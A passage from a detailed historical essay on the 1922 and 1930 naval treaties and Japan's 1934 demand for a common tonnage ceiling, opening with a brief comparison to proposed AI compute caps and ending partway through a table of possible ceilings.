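# Japan's demand for a common upper limit and the collapse of the naval treaty ratios, 1934–36

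## The treaty ratios and what Japan received for accepting them, 1921–1930

Between 1922 and 1936 two treaties limited the world's largest navies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered battleships and aircraft carriers, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 added cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Both set ratios, or fixed relative strengths, which for battleships were 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. In October 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a common upper limit, a single tonnage ceiling under which each navy could build what it chose. The American and British governments refused. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, then left the conference on a replacement treaty, and after 31 December 1936 no treaty limited the total size of the three fleets. Current proposals to cap the computing power that the United States and China use for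 artificial intelligence raise a similar problem, because one country would again start with less than the other and would have to decide what made a smaller share worth accepting.

Japan received concessions in 1922 in return for accepting a lower naval ratio, and its later complaint is hard to judge without knowing what those concessions were.

### Ships, tons and the race of 1919–1921

Capital ships were the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then ranked fleets. A battlecruiser carried guns like a battleship's but had less armour so that it could go faster. The Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), classed any future warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than eight inches in calibre. Displacement is a ship's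 weight, which the treaty measured with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel. A navy's treaty tonnage was the total weight that a treaty allowed it in one class of ship, whether or not it had built that much. Tonnage is a crude measure of fighting power, but according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), the delegates chose it because it was the simplest measure available and because gun calibre, speed, armour and age usually varied with it.

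The three powers came to Washington in 1921 because each faced a building programme that it did not want to pay for. The American Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and after the war the navy's General Board, a committee of senior admirals, wanted to double the programme. Japan was aiming at an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain still had by far the most capital ships, with 42 in January 1919 against 16 American and 14 Japanese, but its fleet was ageing quickly. The Admiralty forecast that if Britain built nothing new, by 1925 it would have one ship designed since the Battle of Jutland in 1916, while the United States would have twelve and Japan eight (Hall, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, 1982). So in 1921 Britain too set aside money to begin four new capital ships.

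Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. Fanning judges that the United States could afford a naval race, while Japan could not and Britain probably could not either. This gave the Americans the stronger bargaining position, though it was weaker than it looked from Tokyo, because Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, doubted that the public would keep paying for battleships. The Senate had already pressed President Harding into seeking a conference. Hughes also wanted to end the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902, which was coming up for renewal.

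### The bargain at Washington

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. The United States would scrap thirty ships, some old and some half-built, totaling 846,000 tons. Britain would scrap 23, including the four it had just ordered. Japan would keep ten ships, totaling about 300,000 tons. None of the three countries would lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

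The finished treaty followed this plan closely. It limited total capital-ship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, and gave France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited aircraft carriers, then still experimental, in the same proportion, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. Besides these quantitative limits on total tonnage, the treaty set qualitative limits on individual ships. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, because Britain and France would not accept a limit, but it held each of these ships to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns.

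The capital-ship ceilings set the size each fleet would reach as old ships were replaced, and the fleets of 1922 did not match them exactly. Foreign Relations of the United States lists 525,850 tons for the United States once it had finished two ships then under construction, 558,950 for Britain and roughly 300,000 for Japan. Japan therefore began with somewhat less than 60 percent of the American tonnage, and it was below its own ceiling by less than half the tonnage of one new battleship.

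Japan had asked for a higher ratio of 10:7, or 70 percent of the American fleet, which its planners considered the minimum needed to defend home waters. The American General Board had wanted to hold Japan to 50 percent, so Hughes's figure of 60 percent was exactly halfway between the two navies' demands. Britain also opposed 70 percent. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted to be able to match the Japanese fleet in the Far East and still have enough ships left to face a European enemy at home.

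Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower ratio for economic reasons, over the objections of more junior officers. He thought that a modern war would depend on a country's whole economic strength, that Japan could keep only as large a force as its economy could support, and that it would lose a naval race against the United States. In a paper drawn up in Tokyo on 28 November, which Hall quotes, the navy's vice-minister wrote that the navy considered 10:7 "absolutely necessary" but the success of the conference "absolutely imperative", since a breakdown would intensify the existing race. The navy would therefore accept Katō's decision if he went below 70 percent. On this reasoning, the first thing Japan received was the end of the American programme, because a ratio of 60 percent was better than the one it could expect if both countries built all they could.

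Japan also kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which was on Hughes's list for scrapping. The ship was new and popular, schoolchildren had given money towards it, and the Japanese delegates refused to give it up. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history site, reports that under the compromise Japan scrapped an older ship instead, the Americans finished two more ships of their newest class, and the British, who had nothing comparable under construction, could build two new ones. In practice, the ratio meant that letting Japan keep one ship of 33,800 tons led to four additional modern ships for the other two navies.

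Japan's larger gain was Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave their bases and defences in much of the western Pacific as they stood. They could not build new fortifications or naval bases there, strengthen coast defences, or expand facilities for repairing and maintaining ships. For the United States, the clause covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii, Alaska proper or the Panama Canal Zone. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the islands east of longitude 110° east, apart from those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore, which lies west of that line, was exempt. Japan accepted the same freeze on the Kuriles, the Bonins, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores, but the clause did not cover its home islands, where it had its main bases.

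A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards within reach, and the clause stopped Britain and the United States from developing them near Japan. The closest ports they could still turn into major bases were Singapore and Pearl Harbor, and Singapore, the nearer, was more than 3,000 miles from the Japanese home islands. Hall concludes that neither could effectively threaten Japan's control of East Asia. On that reading, the 5:5:3 ratio understated Japan's position in the only waters where it expected to fight, because its tonnage was worth more close to home than it would have been in mid-ocean.

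American naval officers read the clause the same way and were angry about it. Captain Dudley Knox argued in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922) that the United States had given up its position in the western Pacific without a matching sacrifice by Japan, and could no longer defend the Philippines. Fanning thinks Knox was right about the strategy, but adds that Hughes and Harding probably knew Americans would never pay to defend the Philippines. If so, Japan gained a good deal from the clause and the United States gave up fairly little, which would help explain why the two countries could trade it for ten points of ratio.

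Japan lost its British alliance in return for these gains. The Four-Power Treaty that replaced it was a much weaker commitment, in which Britain, the United States, France and Japan promised to respect one another's possessions in the Pacific and to consult if a dispute arose. In Tokyo, the main objections to the Washington settlement as a whole came from elderly civilian advisers, who minded losing the alliance and suspected, correctly in Hall's view, that American pressure was behind it.

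### The decoded cables

During the talks the Americans were reading Japan's telegrams. A small code-breaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley, later known as the American Black Chamber, had solved the Japanese diplomatic codes. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a biographical article from the National Security Agency, highlights a cable sent to Katō on 28 November 1921. In it, Tokyo told him to avoid a clash with Britain and America and allowed him to accept 5:5:3 if they pressed him. Yardley's office had translated the cable by 2 December, and Yardley compared reading it to seeing an opponent's hole card in poker. Hughes kept pressing, and the Japanese agreed about a week later.

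The article itself warns that its account of Yardley "may be only 80 percent true", and the cables may have changed little. Hughes had named his figure on 12 November, more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the instruction, so he cannot have got it from the decoded cable. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, argues that Hughes used the intercepts mostly to confirm a plan he had already settled on and hardly altered, although messages read during the summer had already suggested that Japan would compromise. The agency's own history, NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), describes the decrypts as being of "mixed importance", some timely and others less current than the newspapers, but credits them with helping to bring Japan down to its minimum. The vice-minister's paper, dated the same day as the cable, shows that the navy ministry was ready to yield for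 its own reasons. The cables most likely kept Hughes from making a concession, such as offering 65 percent, to rescue the conference, which is a smaller effect than Yardley claimed.

Yardley lost his job when the State Department closed his office in 1929, and in 1931 he described its codebreaking in a book that sold well abroad. By the time the ratios came up for renewal, anyone in Japan could know that the Americans had read the Japanese government's instructions to its negotiators.

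### London, 1930: class by class

With battleships frozen, competition moved to cruisers, especially the largest the Washington treaty allowed, which were 10,000-ton ships with eight-inch guns. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them. The three powers succeeded at London in 1930, where they capped every class of sizeable warship for the first time.

Japan again sought 70 percent. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Prime Minister Hamaguchi's cabinet resolved in November 1929 to demand 70 percent of the American tonnage in auxiliary ships as a whole (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), 70 percent in heavy cruisers taken separately, and 78,000 tons of submarines, which was what Japan then had. The United States objected strongly. The table gives the outcome in tons. The cruiser, destroyer and submarine figures come from the treaty text in NavWeaps'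 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the Washington ceilings are listed above them. Heavy cruisers here are those with guns of more than 6.1 inches.

| Class of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60.0% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60.0% |
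| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100.0% |
| **Auxiliary ships together** | **526,200** | **541,700** | **367,050** | **69.75%** |
| **All classes** | **1,186,200** | **1,201,700** | **763,050** | **64.3%** |

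Japan got nearly all of its first demand, which was for 70 percent of the American auxiliary tonnage. That would have been 368,340 tons, and Japan fell short of it by 1,290, about the weight of one destroyer. Without submarines, however, Japan's share drops to 66.4 percent. Equality in submarines was also a smaller concession than it appears in the table, because Japan had to cut the 78,000 tons it had wanted to keep by a third, and the Americans and British would have been glad to abolish submarines altogether.

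In heavy cruisers, the nearest thing to a battleship that anyone could still build, Japan had to accept 60 percent of American tonnage, but the treaty delayed the full effect. It allowed the United States eighteen such ships to Japan's twelve, but the United States was expected to have only fifteen by 1935. Under Article 18, the Americans could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. At 10,000 tons each, fifteen American ships would leave Japan with 72 percent. The sixteenth would lower that to 68, the seventeenth to 64, and the eighteenth to 60. Japan could therefore have the 70 percent it had asked for during most of the treaty's life, and the 60 percent ratio would take full effect only in 1938, after the treaty had expired. This let Hamaguchi's government defend the bargain at home. It also meant that Japan's position would worsen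 each year if the treaty were simply renewed. Article 23 expressly left every party free to take a new position at the next conference.

The London treaty kept the Washington ceilings for capital ships and reduced the fleets to fit them. The United States gave up three ships, Britain five and Japan one, the *Hiei*, which it could keep as a training vessel with much of its armour and armament removed. That left the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine, a ratio of 5:5:3 in number of ships as well as in tonnage. The three powers also extended the building holiday by agreeing to lay down no replacement capital ships before the end of 1936.

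Two further terms mattered later. Article 21, the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits in cruisers, destroyers or submarines if new building by a country outside the three-power agreement threatened its security. That party had to state how much it would add and why, and the other two could then add in proportion. The parties also agreed to tell one another when they laid down and completed ships, and to give each ship's displacement, dimensions and guns. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Any attaché could watch a shipyard during the years it took to build a battleship, but a country could misstate a ship's exact weight much more easily than it could hide the ship.

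### How the treaties could end

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless one of the five parties gave the American government two years' written notice, called a denunciation. A power that wanted to be free at the earliest date had to give notice by 31 December 1934. If it waited, the limits would hold until two years after the notice arrived. A single denunciation ended the treaty for all five, so the others would have to sign a new one to keep the limits among themselves. All five also had to meet in conference within a year of the notice. A dissatisfied power could seek changes without ending the treaty, since Article XXI obliged the parties to confer if one of them thought that changed circumstances had affected its security. Any amendment, however, needed the agreement of all.

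The London treaty, by contrast, expired automatically on 31 December 1936, except for two sets of rules. Some technical rules on carriers lasted as long as the Washington treaty, and the rules on submarine warfare had no time limit. The submarine rules forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The parties were to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement treaty.

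If no government acted, the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines would expire at the end of 1936, while those on capital ships and carriers would remain. To end the 5:5:3 ratio then too, Japan had to give notice by the end of 1934, before the conference met. It could not withdraw from the ratio without ending the rest of the treaty, including Article XIX, which would leave the United States free to fortify Guam and the Philippines, and Britain free to fortify Hong Kong.

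## How Japan's navy came to demand equality, 1930–1934

At London in 1930 Japan was still asking for a ratio of 70 percent, but in September 1934 its cabinet decided to ask for equality and to end the Washington treaty. The navy's war plan did not require equality, since its planners had taught for a quarter of a century that 70 percent was enough to defend Japan. By 1934, however, officers who rejected the ratios had taken control of the navy after a bitter dispute over the 1930 treaty, and the United States had begun to build the ships the treaties had always allowed it.

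### Why 70 percent

The 70 percent figure came from the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, in the years around Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05. Two instructors there, Akiyama Saneyuki and Satō Tetsutarō, studied past sea battles, and Satō concluded that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the fleet defending against it. By that test, ten American ships would be slightly too few to attack seven Japanese ships, which they would outnumber by 43 percent, but more than enough to attack six, which they would outnumber by 67 percent.

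Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a rule in 1914 that helps to explain why ten points of ratio could matter so much. If all the ships are equally good and each can fire at any enemy ship, each fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. If A is the number of American ships, J the number of Japanese ships and k the rate at which one ship destroys enemy ships, then dA/dt = −kJ and dJ/dt = −kA. A² − J² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its number of ships.

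Six ships against ten therefore means a strength of 36 against 100, and seven against ten means 49 against 100, so a seventh ship raises Japan's strength by more than a third. In a fight to the finish, the ten would sink the six and have eight ships left (the square root of 100 − 36), or sink the seven and have about seven left. The weaker fleet does so badly because each loss reduces its fire, which slows the enemy's losses. In a battleship action worked out on NavWeaps, the stronger fleet sinks one opponent after 14 minutes and a second after 28, but doesn't lose a ship until 35 minutes have passed. It then has three ships against two, and it sinks those two without losing another.

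The rule is a simplification, because real ships differ and cannot all fire at once. The Japanese did not derive their figure from it, since Akiyama and Satō were teaching before Lanchester published. But the rule does show that 70 percent was not enough to win a straightforward battle. The planners meant to sink part of the American fleet before the battle, while it was crossing the Pacific. If submarines and destroyers sank three of every ten American ships, a Japanese fleet of seven could fight on even terms, whereas a fleet of six needed them to sink four. The 1930 treaty left the United States fifteen battleships and Japan nine, so Japan would have had to sink six in advance, compared with four or five at a 70 percent ratio.

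In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* (1977), the historian Mark Peattie traces this plan to the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, where Japan destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world. Akiyama had drafted a seven-stage battle plan that began with torpedo attacks on the approaching Russians, followed by a general fleet action and more attacks at night. The victory persuaded the navy that the method worked. But the Russians entered the strait undetected, so the Japanese could not make the early attacks, and Tōgō's battle line met a fleet that no earlier attack had weakened. Tsushima was therefore good evidence for Japanese gunnery and night torpedo attacks, but little evidence that light forces could weaken a fleet before the main battle, the part of the plan on which the 70 percent figure depended.

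According to Bailey's *Military Strategy*, the navy moved the expected site of its decisive battle further and further east between 1907 and 1940 but scarcely changed its force ratios, which it had worked out for a defensive campaign. By the 1930s Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa, the commander of the Combined Fleet, was planning submarine attacks in the central Pacific. An officer who said that Japan needed 70 percent to defend itself was by then talking about defending a much larger area.

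These plans made the London treaty of 1930 harder for many officers to accept than the Washington treaty, although its overall ratio was more generous. During the 1920s the navy had built cruisers, destroyers and submarines to make up for the battleships it could not have, and the London treaty now limited all three. The cut in submarines took away ships the navy had counted on to wear down the American fleet. Land-based aircraft remained unlimited, and after 1930 the navy began to develop long-range bombers to attack ships, but at the time of the treaty few officers thought aircraft could replace submarines.

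### The dispute over the right of supreme command

The Japanese constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of the two general staffs advised him on it without going through the cabinet. A separate article gave the emperor the power to fix the size of the forces. Cabinets treated this power as their responsibility, since ships cost money and cabinets proposed the budget. A naval treaty fell under both articles, because it set the size of the fleet and so limited which war plans the fleet could carry out.

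Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff, insisted that he could not defend Japan with the tonnage on offer in London. He had also opposed the 60 percent ratio at Washington, as an adviser to Katō Tomosaburō (no relation). *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan* (Bose, 2020) describes him as one of the officers who used the American naval theorist's ideas to press for a bigger fleet. Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled him and on 1 April 1930 told the delegates to accept. Katō took his objections to the emperor the next day, and in June he resigned. The Seiyūkai, the opposition party in parliament, joined the attack, charging that the cabinet had infringed the right of supreme command by settling the navy's strength against the advice of its chief of staff.

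Hamaguchi won the argument, and Japan ratified the treaty in October. In November a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the Seiyūkai in 1930 when it accused Hamaguchi. Inukai's death ended government by party leaders in pre-war Japan, and the next two prime ministers were both retired admirals. Andrade, in the 1966 doctoral thesis *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, considers the London treaty a major factor in shifting power from civilian authority to the militarists. If that is right, the treaty helped to destroy the kind of government that had been willing to sign it, though the economic depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 also contributed.

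The dispute also divided the navy's senior officers. The Treaty Faction, which was strongest in the Navy Ministry, disliked the ratios but thought the limits restrained the United States more than Japan, because the United States could afford to build so much more. The Fleet Faction, led by Katō and Suetsugu, expected a war with the United States and believed Japan would do better with no treaty. The two factions disagreed largely about what the Americans would do if nothing restrained them. Katō Tomosaburō, who died in 1923, had answered that question in 1921 by comparing the two economies.

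In February 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, an admiral and member of the imperial family, became chief of the Naval General Staff. He sympathised with the Fleet Faction, and his rank made it awkward for any minister to contradict him. Prince Saionji, the elderly statesman who advised the emperor on the choice of prime ministers, said in 1933 that he wanted Fushimi out of the post "by some means or other", but Fushimi stayed (quoted in Trotter 1974, *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934*). That autumn the staff won new regulations that gave it a larger say over the size of the fleet, which until then the Navy Ministry had mainly decided.

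Admiral Ōsumi Mineo, who returned as navy minister in January 1933, removed the Treaty Faction from the active list. That year he forced Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the vice-minister who had steered the 1930 treaty through the navy, and Taniguchi Naomi, Katō's successor as chief of staff, to retire. In March 1934 he retired Sakonji Seizō, who had gone to London with the delegation, and that December Hori Teikichi, who had run the ministry's naval affairs bureau during the dispute. By the time the navy settled its policy for the next conference, most of the senior officers who could have defended the ratios from experience had lost their posts or any influence over the decision.

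### The ships the United States had not built

The United States had about as many battleships as the treaties allowed but was far below its limits in most other classes. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill for the carriers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines the navy needed to reach its limits by 1936. According to Andrade, they would have totaled 240,100 tons and cost more than $500 million. That tonnage was half of what the treaties allowed the United States in those four classes. Congress took no action on the bill.

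The American shortfall helped Japan considerably. On Britten's figures, the United States had 66,000 tons of carriers of the 135,000 it was allowed, while Japan's two large carriers came to 53,800 tons, or 82 percent of the American total instead of the treaty ratio of 60 percent. If the United States had built the permitted heavy cruisers but nothing in Britten's bill, and Japan had built up to all its own limits, Japan would have had about 81 percent of American tonnage by 1936, compared with the 64 percent the treaties allowed. This calculation exaggerates Japan's position somewhat, because it counts only ships within the treaties' age limits and the United States had many older destroyers that could still fight. But it suggests that a Japanese officer could sign a treaty limiting Japan to 60 or 70 percent of American tonnage and reasonably expect to have more.

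American politicians gave him good grounds for expecting it. When Senator David Walsh proposed that the Senate declare its intention to build everything the London treaty allowed by 1936, an earlier resolution of his to the same effect had already lost overwhelmingly. President Hoover regarded the treaty as a step towards further disarmament and did not support expanding the navy to the treaty's limits. On 12 September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters after talking to Hoover that "no wars are on now and no wars are in sight".

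Franklin Roosevelt changed the policy soon after he took office in March 1933. That June he set aside $238 million of public-works money for 32 new warships. On 27 March 1934 he signed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits in every class and to replace ships as they grew too old. The Act provided no money, so Congress still had to vote funds each year. Even so, the United States now had a standing plan to build the full fleet the treaties allowed, and Japan could expect its actual strength in carriers and heavy cruisers to fall back to its treaty limit of 60 percent of the American level.

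Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought that this upset the basis of Japanese policy. In December 1934 he told Washington that Japan had formed its naval policy on the premise that the United States would never build up to treaty strength (Grew, 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). The record of the last two administrations, the apparent strength of American pacifists and the depression had all supported that premise. He concluded that the United States should build faster, and that Japan would look for a compromise once the ships were complete. He admitted that this was guesswork. A Japanese admiral could conclude from the same facts that Japan should instead leave the treaties before the American ships were ready.

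The Act cannot have been the origin of the demand, however, because Japanese hostility to the ratios was older. In January 1934, two months before Roosevelt signed it, Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, warned Atherton, the American chargé in London, that if Britain and the United States refused to revise the ratio, Japan would treat the London treaty as ended and consider itself free to build. The Act more likely made an existing demand urgent. It also weakened the Treaty Faction's best practical argument, that Japan could tolerate an unfavourable ratio as long as the Americans did not build up to their treaty limit.

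### The decision of summer 1934

Ōsumi committed himself in public before the cabinet had agreed on anything. According to the Press Association's *The Japanese Navy*, he told prefectural governors on 9 May that the coming conference affected "the national destiny" and that Japan had to take the chance to free itself from the naval treaties. The diplomats were more cautious. In early June Matsudaira Tsuneo, the ambassador in London, was still assuring the British that Japan had made no official claim for a higher ratio. On 14 June the American embassy in Tokyo reported that the Foreign Ministry and the navy disagreed about ending the Washington treaty, according to the summary in the State Department's *List of Papers*.

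The cabinet fell in July over a financial scandal, and Admiral Okada Keisuke formed a new one. Okada had helped persuade the navy to accept the London treaty in 1930, and Saionji picked him partly for that reason. Yoshida Shigeru, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, explained the choice to Grew in September, saying that Saionji wanted the conference to succeed. But Okada kept Ōsumi as navy minister and had little room to refuse him. By law only a serving or retired officer could be navy minister, and if Ōsumi had resigned and the navy had declined to name a successor, the cabinet would have fallen.

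Within days, in mid-July, a meeting of the navy's leaders, with Fushimi and Suetsugu present, approved a programme for Ōsumi to put to the cabinet. The United Press Association's *Naval Policy* summarised it in five points. Japan would regain "independence in national defence" by abolishing the ratios, adopt a definite naval policy towards Manchukuo, the state it had set up in Manchuria, keep the Pacific islands it held under a League of Nations mandate, and maintain its full defensive strength. Britain and the United States should reduce their fleets towards Japan's level. Okada's policy statement of 20 July was milder. He promised to strengthen the national defences and, in the words of Papers Past's *Japanese Policy*, to pursue Japan's claims at the conference by "fair and adequate means".

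By the end of August the Foreign Ministry was defending most of the navy's case. Its spokesman announced that Japan would bring a new scheme to London and would have to give notice under the Washington treaty only if the other powers refused it, the Auckland Star (1934) reported. On 7 September the government decided to ask for equality and to denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year. It seems to have dropped the spokesman's condition by then. Hirota Kōki, the foreign minister, said of the treaties that day, "We must terminate them", however far the other powers went to meet Japan's proposals. Trotter takes the remark from the memoirs of Saionji's secretary.

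Hirota gave foreigners a different impression. On 10 September he authorised Yoshida to tell the British and American ambassadors that Japan's position would not necessarily be as rigid as the Japanese press made it appear. Yoshida explained to Grew that Hirota could not say so himself until the navy had completed its plans. On 25 September Hirota went further. According to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, he told Neville that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or the American. He hoped instead for an agreement that no power would increase the total tonnage it had on 1 January 1937.

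These statements are compatible if Hirota regarded the end of the treaty as settled and the terms of a replacement as open. They are also consistent with his having lost the argument at home and trying to limit the damage abroad. His proposed freeze would have fixed the fleets at their existing tonnage, without counting Vinson–Trammell ships still unfinished at the start of 1937. Japan could then have kept much of the advantage it owed to American neglect without building more ships.

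Public opinion made it increasingly hard for the government to compromise, though the navy had done much to create that opinion. Officers had spent months telling audiences that the ratios endangered the country, and by December Grew thought that Japan's leaders had left themselves no way to back down. He noticed that newspapers contradicted themselves by insisting that Japan could not defend its shores with less than parity while boasting that its navy was already stronger than the American one and would easily win a war. TIME's *Words of Warning* reported that when Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, defended the treaties in a speech, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman replied that no Japanese government "could last one day" if it compromised on ending them. A government has an obvious reason to say this during a negotiation, and Grew believed that the same leaders could reshape public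 opinion again if they had to.

### Security, status, money and faction

Japanese officers had reason to worry about security. The army's conquest of Manchuria had set Japan against the United States, and from 1932 most of the American fleet was in the Pacific. In October of that year Debuchi Katsuji, the Japanese ambassador to Washington, told Grew that the presence of the American Atlantic Fleet on the West Coast was giving people in Japan an excuse for war talk and naval preparations. Debuchi, who had just spent two hours with the emperor, hoped that the ships would go home after their manoeuvres. But fear of the American fleet explains a demand for 70 percent better than a demand for equality, since the navy's doctrine held that 70 was enough. Hirota's assurance that Japan would not build an equal fleet supports this view, as does a statement the navy minister made in December 1936, when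 Japan was almost free of the treaties. Grew (1936) reported from the Japanese press that the minister had told party representatives that the new building programme did not aim at equal numbers.

Japan did not expect to build up to the common limit, so its demand makes more sense as a claim to status. Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, sent to London to present the navy's case, told reporters on his arrival in October that the plan was based on equal rights for all the countries concerned. In the same interview, which appears in Papers Past's *Naval Parleys*, he said that equal rights would also give each country security, and that Japan did not welcome the strengthening of Britain's base at Singapore but was not unduly anxious about it. Status and security were hard to separate in this argument. The 5:5:3 ratio showed Japanese voters that their country ranked below two others, and it also left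 the navy short of battleships.

After his September visit, Yoshida sent Grew a letter that the embassy took as a hint that the budget might be the controlling factor in Japanese policy. In October the embassy reported further information supporting this reading, and Grew's figures make it plausible. He calculated that the army and navy were taking about 47 percent of a national budget of 2.19 billion yen for 1935–36, and that the national debt would reach 9.88 billion yen in 1936, compared with an estimated national income of 10.6 billion for 1930. Admiral Kobayashi Seizō, a member of the Supreme War Council, said in June 1935 that Japan could not possibly compete with the United States in a building race and did not wish to.

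Such poverty was a reason to want a treaty, and it cannot explain why the navy wanted to end the existing one. But it may explain the form of the demand. In its July programme, the navy called on Britain and the United States to reduce their fleets towards Japan's strength, and equality reached that way would have cost Japan very little. The hints about money also came from Hirota, the foreign minister, through an intermediary. Hirota did not control naval policy, so the hints are better evidence of his worries than of what Ōsumi or Fushimi wanted.

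The clearest evidence concerns factions within the navy. Yoshida told Grew that the views of the navy minister, Ōsumi, were fairly close to those of Okada and Hirota, but that he had to placate a strong group of intransigent admirals, and that "minorities have sometimes won out over majorities". The following June Grew relayed a similar account from his naval attaché. In this account, a group of senior officers, including Nomura Kichisaburō, Nagano Osami and Kobayashi, hoped that time would moderate the younger officers, whom Katō, Suetsugu and Yamamoto supported. Ōsumi might have sided with the younger men for tactical reasons and to keep order in the fleet. Both reports came from people who wanted the Americans to believe that moderates still mattered in Tokyo, so they may understate the conviction of Ōsumi, who had spent two years retiring the moderates.

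Factional pressure explains why the government decided to end the treaty before it had heard any counter-offer, which the other motives do not. A cabinet concerned only with security could have held out for 70 percent, and one concerned only with cost could have let the treaty run on. The Fleet Faction wanted to be free of limits, and the navy had apparently begun to plan on that basis. Trotter notes that Japan had to denounce the Washington treaty before it could launch, as scheduled in 1937, the ships it was building in 1934.

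## What the common upper limit would have done to the three fleets, October 1934

Yamamoto and Matsudaira presented Japan's plan orally to the British and the Americans in London in the fourth week of October 1934. According to the Dominion's *London Naval Talks* (1934), no single document contained it. Its terms have to come from newspaper summaries, a statement the Japanese Foreign Office issued that December, and the people who rejected it. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, gave the fullest account of how the plan would work, but he gave it in January 1936, in a speech explaining why the United States would not accept it. His account agrees with the Foreign Office statement on the main points.

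### The terms

Yamamoto told reporters that Japan wanted "global tonnage" in place of the ratios. Every navy would have the same total tonnage and could divide it among types of ship as it liked, instead of having a separate allowance for each class. A British summary from the end of October, in Papers Past's *Naval Talks in London*, described this as a common upper limit "with considerable freedom inside the tonnage total".

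Even without extra tonnage, the freedom would have let Japan build more of the submarines on which its war plan relied. Giving up one 35,000-ton battleship would have made room for seventeen submarines of 2,000 tons. Hall recounts that Captain Shimomura Shōsuke of the Naval General Staff told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that Japan might be satisfied with its existing total, with some adjustments inside it, if the powers conceded it "the right to build what she feels is necessary". The navy sent Shimomura abroad that summer to sound out the other powers, but he made the remark before its leaders approved their programme in July, so it is weak evidence of what they would have settled for in October.

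Japan wanted a low common limit. The Foreign Office's statement, printed in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, called for "the lowest one possible". According to Davis, the Japanese hoped for a figure that would make even Japan reduce its fleet substantially. Any navy above the limit would have to scrap or sink ships to reach it, and any navy below could build up to it.

Davis also reported that the Japanese recognised differences in countries' vulnerability, responsibilities and needs, and offered a small adjustment in tonnage to allow for them. This offer may have come later than the rest of the plan, because Yamamoto's position in October 1934 left little room for special allowances. Papers Past reported him as saying that each country should have the minimum it needed for defence, whatever the length of its coastline or sea routes.

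The other half of the plan dealt with types of ship. Saito Hiroshi, Japan's ambassador in Washington, described the aim as "the total abolition or the utmost limitation of aggressive war vessels" (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). This was meant to make it hard for any navy to attack another and easy for each to defend itself. The proposal was aimed mainly at battleships and aircraft carriers, according to the World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks of the 1935 Naval Conference*. The Japanese also classed heavy cruisers as offensive, but submarines as defensive. The Americans and the British doubted that anyone could separate offensive ships from defensive ones.

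### The ceiling at different heights

The effect of a common limit depends almost entirely on where it is set. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 allowed the United States a total of 1,186,200 tons, Britain 1,201,700 and Japan 763,050. The table shows how much each navy's permitted tonnage would have risen or fallen from these figures under four possible ceilings. The last row shows the 20 percent cut for all three navies that President Roosevelt proposed instead.

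| Limit | United States | Britain | Japan | Three navies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at Britain's level (1,201,700 tons) | +15,500 | 0 | +438,650 | +454,150 |
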